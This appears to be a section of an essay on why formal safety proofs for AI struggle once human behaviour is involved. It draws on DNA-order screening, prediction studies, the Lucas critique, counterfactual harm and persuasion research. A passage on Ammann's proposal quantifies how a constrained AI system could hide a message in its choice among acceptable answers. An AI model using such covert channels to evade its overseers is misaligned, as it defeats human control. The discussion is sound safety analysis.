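The narrow claim, that the machine does not make sequences on this list or close to them, has an exact definition. The machine must refuse an order if any stretch of it is within a chosen distance of a listed sequence. For example, if the list contained only ACGTAC and the chosen distance were one letter, the machine would have to refuse any order containing ACGTAC or one of the 18 six-letter sequences that differ from it by one letter. A mathematician can prove that a program follows this rule without a model of a cell or a patient, just as with the program that never commands more than nine minutes of heating.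 Engineers then have to show that the machine makes only what the program approves and that nobody can bypass the program or alter the list, which is difficult but ordinary security engineering.

The proof doesn't check the biological knowledge behind the list of dangerous sequences. A sequence that nobody has recognised as dangerous won't be on the list, and a harmful sequence needn't resemble a listed one. The proof also covers only machines that have the program. The rule blocks some legitimate orders too, because vaccine developers have to work with parts of dangerous organisms. Many DNA manufacturers already compare orders with lists of regulated organisms, check who their customers are and have staff look into doubtful cases. A proof would add assurance that the comparison has no bugs and that nobody has switched it off, but people would still have to judge the customers.

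A factory that always makes the same few products could reverse the rule and make only sequences on an approved list. This would exclude unknown dangers along with everything else new. The evidence that the approved sequences are safe would come from trials and years of use. This suits a plant that produces one vaccine, but a research laboratory couldn't work that way, because most of what it orders is new.

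## Models of people and societies

The safety of a factory that makes only approved DNA sequences still depends on people having judged the sequences correctly and not misusing the product. Safety claims about chatbots, medical advice and the economy depend on people much more directly. People are hard to model because individual lives are hard to predict, people change their behaviour when somebody acts on a model of them, and they disagree about what the model's variables should be.

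### Predicting individual lives

In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 research teams tried to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds and their families, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted. Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results in 2020. The data covered 4,242 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables on each from the child's birth to age nine. The teams saw the age-15 outcomes for half of the families and predicted them for others.

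The organisers scored predictions on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 is perfect. The best scores were about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller than when guessing the average. The best teams did only slightly better than a simple statistical model with four variables, so more elaborate methods evidently didn't help much, though different data might.

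Crowds are easier to predict than individuals when people act independently. If each of a million households independently has a 5 per cent chance of boiling a kettle in a given minute, the number that do so will almost always be within 700 of 50,000. The calculation fails at half-time in a big football match, because many households put the kettle on at once. An AI system that offers every household cheap electricity at the same hour could cause a similar surge. An engineer could instead calculate the maximum demand from the main fuses, which limit each household to about 23 kilowatts. That limit holds whatever people do, but for a million homes it is 23 gigawatts, far more than they use.

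### Simulated people

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, introduced Centaur, a language model that they trained further on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Its average error score on participants it hadn't seen was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for specialised models from psychology and 0.58 for the same language model without the extra training. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person made, compared with about 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

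Those scores measure how well a model predicts a person's next choice when it knows all their earlier choices. A verifier that looks further ahead needs a model that can run on its own predictions. Suppose a person presses the left button 55 times and then, because the left button has stopped paying, presses the right button 45 times. The rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of the 99 later choices correctly, but a simulation that follows this rule never switches buttons.

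Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, ran Centaur on its own choices in a task of this kind, and in some runs it never switched. In another task from its training data, Centaur failed to reproduce the way people explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues had found its winnings and exploration in that task human-like, so how human-like Centaur appears depends partly on which features of behaviour researchers measure. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, a model built for that test did better than Centaur.

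Critics also suspected that Centaur merely continues patterns in a person's past choices. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this on smaller models they had trained on the same data. When the researchers masked what participants saw and what resulted from each choice, the models lost 75.7 per cent of what they had learned, so they weren't relying on past choices alone. Some models with fewer than a billion parameters matched a 70-billion-parameter copy of Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. But on 18 experiments outside the training data, only three of the fourteen models beat the best model not trained on human choices. Oh and Gobet say such models' estimates are unvalidated for kinds of experiment not in the training data.

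Other critics question whether Centaur is a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025) argues that it leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) grants that such models may predict behaviour in experiments increasingly well, but denies that they lead to a unified theory. A safety proof needs a limit on the model's error rather than a theory of the mind, and none of these tests provides such a limit for new situations.

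Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had a language model use each transcript to answer questions as that person would. On a standard survey of social attitudes, the simulations matched the person's answer about 69 per cent of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their answers 81 per cent of the time. The often-quoted figure of 85 per cent is the first rate divided by the second, but the simulations still got nearly a third of the answers wrong.

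New questions seem harder. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built simulated copies of people from their earlier survey answers and compared them with the same people in 19 new studies. The correlation between the copies' answers and the people's averaged only about 0.2. The copies' answers also varied less than the people's, which is a serious fault in a safety model because harm often comes from unusual behaviour.

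### People who react to the model

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a model fitted to past behaviour can fail when a government uses it to choose a new policy. Suppose that unemployment, in per cent, follows

5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose people have expected inflation of 2 per cent for years, and the actual figure has varied around that. A statistician correctly finds that each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment, so the government raises inflation to 6 per cent, hoping to cut unemployment from 5 per cent to 3. This works at first, but once people expect 6 per cent inflation, unemployment returns to 5 per cent and inflation stays at 6. Lucas proposed modelling people's aims and how they form expectations, which a new policy might not change, but these are even harder to observe than unemployment.

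Publishing a forecast can also make it false. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between a motorway and a back road. If an app forecasts f cars on the motorway, 900 − 0.5f drivers take it. When the app forecasts 900 cars, only 450 drivers take the motorway, but when it forecasts 600, 600 do. If the app starts at 900 and keeps replacing its forecast with the last result, its forecasts go to 450, 675, 562 and so on, and settle at 600. If drivers react more strongly and the number is 1,500 − 1.5f, a forecast of 600 is still correct, but an app that starts at 700 goes to 450, 825 and then about 260. The swings grow, as in a control loop with too much gain.

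Other forecasts come true because people act on them. In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because depositors believe a rumour that it will fail and withdraw their money.

A model can be sound even when people react to its forecasts. In the first version of the motorway example, between 400 and 900 drivers take the motorway whatever the app forecasts, so a proof that the road can carry 900 cars covers every forecast. But that range comes from drivers' reactions to past forecasts, and an AI system that searches for effective messages may find untried ones that could move the number of drivers outside it.

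### Disputed variables

Suppose two districts each have 1,000 thefts a year, and the police record 400 in one and 200 in the other because they patrol the first more heavily. A model of recorded crime will show twice as much theft in the first district. If the police respond by sending more patrols there, they will record more thefts, and the model will seem right. A survey of victims could correct the count, but it couldn't settle how to weigh a prevented theft against the effect of heavy policing on innocent residents.

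In the original plan for Safeguarded AI, which Ammann has since replaced, Dalrymple warns that even a fully transparent model of crime or social outcomes can encode bias in ways that are hard to notice. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that "harm" is vague, and that people disagree about borderline cases. They suggest using several specifications at once. If a system satisfies every definition that people seriously defend, the dispute no longer matters for that system. But sometimes no system can satisfy them all. For example, a medical adviser with bad news can't satisfy both a rule that counts distress as harm and one that counts withheld information as harm.

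### Allowing any behaviour in a set

In the nondeterministic models that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for human behaviour, each person has a set of possible behaviours, which may involve chance, and the verifier has to prove that the specification holds for all of them:

P(harm | s, h) ≤ ε for every h in H.

Here s is the system, ε is the acceptable probability of harm, and H is the set of ways people might behave, including how they react to the system. For example, a model of a hospital's drug cabinet could let a nurse try any drawer at any time. If the cabinet unlocks only the current patient's drawer, a proof that the nurse can't take another patient's drugs holds whether the nurse is tired or careful.

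If a model allows every human behaviour, nobody can use it to prove that no user comes to harm. The set H of allowed behaviours then includes that of a man who injures himself whatever the system does. His probability of harm is 1 even if the system is switched off, so the proof fails for safe and dangerous systems alike.

The modeller could instead cap each user's chance of injuring himself at, say, 1 in 10,000 a year. With a million users, the model would still allow an average of 100 injuries a year, and the system might not be at fault for any of them.

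### Harm compared with doing nothing

The original plan for Safeguarded AI has a better repair, which Ammann keeps in the 2026 version. The specification limits the probability of harm only for people who would have come to no harm if the system had done nothing:

P(harm | s, h) ≤ ε for every h in H with P(harm | nothing, h) = 0.

The man who would injure himself whatever the system does no longer counts against it. But if H still allows every possible reaction, it also includes someone who is fine when the system outputs nothing and injures himself after reading "good morning". Only a system with no effect on people could then pass, so the modeller still needs evidence about how people react.

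The comparison also requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that in a trial of medical advice, 100 of the 1,000 people who receive it come to harm, and so do 100 of the 1,000 who don't. The advice may have had no effect, or it may have harmed 100 people and saved another 100. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the advice, so the trial shows only that the advice harmed between 0 and 10 per cent of people. If one person in 1,000 came to harm in each group, the upper limit would be 0.1 per cent (ignoring sampling error), so the method works best where harm is rare without the system.

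*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm with causal models and shows that any definition based only on what actually happened conflicts with basic intuitions in some cases.

Somebody also has to decide what "doing nothing" means. If the controller of a moving car does nothing, the car may hit everyone in its path. The specification wouldn't protect these people, because they would have been hit anyway. A better comparison is what the car's backup controller would do. For an adviser that people have relied on for years, silence could itself be harmful.

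### Persuasion

Dickson argues that nobody could model whether a chatbot's answer will spread misinformation. A user might post it online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the modeller doesn't know whose minds to include. Checking that each statement is true isn't enough, because a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context.

If a world model allows any human reaction to any message, the worst case is the same for an honest answer and a manipulative one, so a verifier has to approve both or reject both. Telling them apart requires evidence about how people react to each.

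In a 2025 study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 19 language models discussed political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. But such studies mainly measure averages. An average shift of 10 points on a 100-point scale could mean that everybody moved 10 points, or that one person in ten moved from one end to the other and the rest didn't move.

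Defending guaranteed safe AI, Ammann said that it is meant for systems that may be unsafe to interact with directly, partly because they could exploit human psychology. A critic asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or write a specification that rules out exploiting it. If the plan was to use such systems only for tasks with provably correct and unique solutions, the critic asked, how much valuable work would that cover?

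Ammann's defence does propose something like this. If a proof shows that exactly one answer is correct, the system can only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,024 different schedules are acceptable, the choice among them can convey 10 bits, enough for two letters of a hidden message. Even at one bit per question, the system could convey about 125 characters over 1,000 questions. Engineers can enforce such a limit without modelling human psychology, but it rules out ordinary conversation. The critic is therefore right that the proposal avoids the problem of modelling minds rather than solving it.

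### Rules that hold whatever people do

Proofs in social settings work best when the specification covers something that a machine or a rule controls. If a bank's program lets at most £300 a day leave an account, the customer can lose at most £2,100 from it in a week. This limit holds however cleverly a fraudster lies, because the proof depends only on what the program pays out, not on what the customer believes.

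Dalrymple and colleagues give the similar example of a machine that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials. If the machine picks a random six-digit code and locks after five wrong attempts, a stranger who can only guess has at most a 5 in 1,000,000 chance of getting in. If people pick their own codes, the true chance is higher, because many choose codes like 123456. The proof also doesn't cover an employee who tells a stranger the code.

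In 1961, William Vickrey analysed sealed-bid auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth £100 to a buyer. If the highest rival bid is £80, a bid of £100 wins and she pays £80. If the highest rival bid is £120, she could win only by paying £20 more than the painting is worth to her. Bidding less than £100 never lowers the price she pays if she wins, and it may lose her the painting. Bidding exactly £100 is therefore at least as good as any other bid, whatever the others bid. The proof doesn't show that people will bid this way, and in laboratory auctions of this kind many bid more than the item is worth to them.

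Traffic rules make driving easier to model because most drivers follow them. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook" that ranks the rules, so that a car could cross a solid line to avoid a pedestrian, for example. Like a proof about safe following distances, a proof that assumes other drivers obey the rules shows only that the car won't cause an accident.

Engineers can also allow for some rule-breaking. A car travelling at 10 metres per second takes two seconds to clear a junction 20 metres across. If the lights stay red in every direction for three seconds between greens, a driver who enters up to one second after the light turns red will be clear before the cross traffic starts. The proof doesn't cover drivers who enter later. Cameras and fines make such drivers rarer but can't rule them out.
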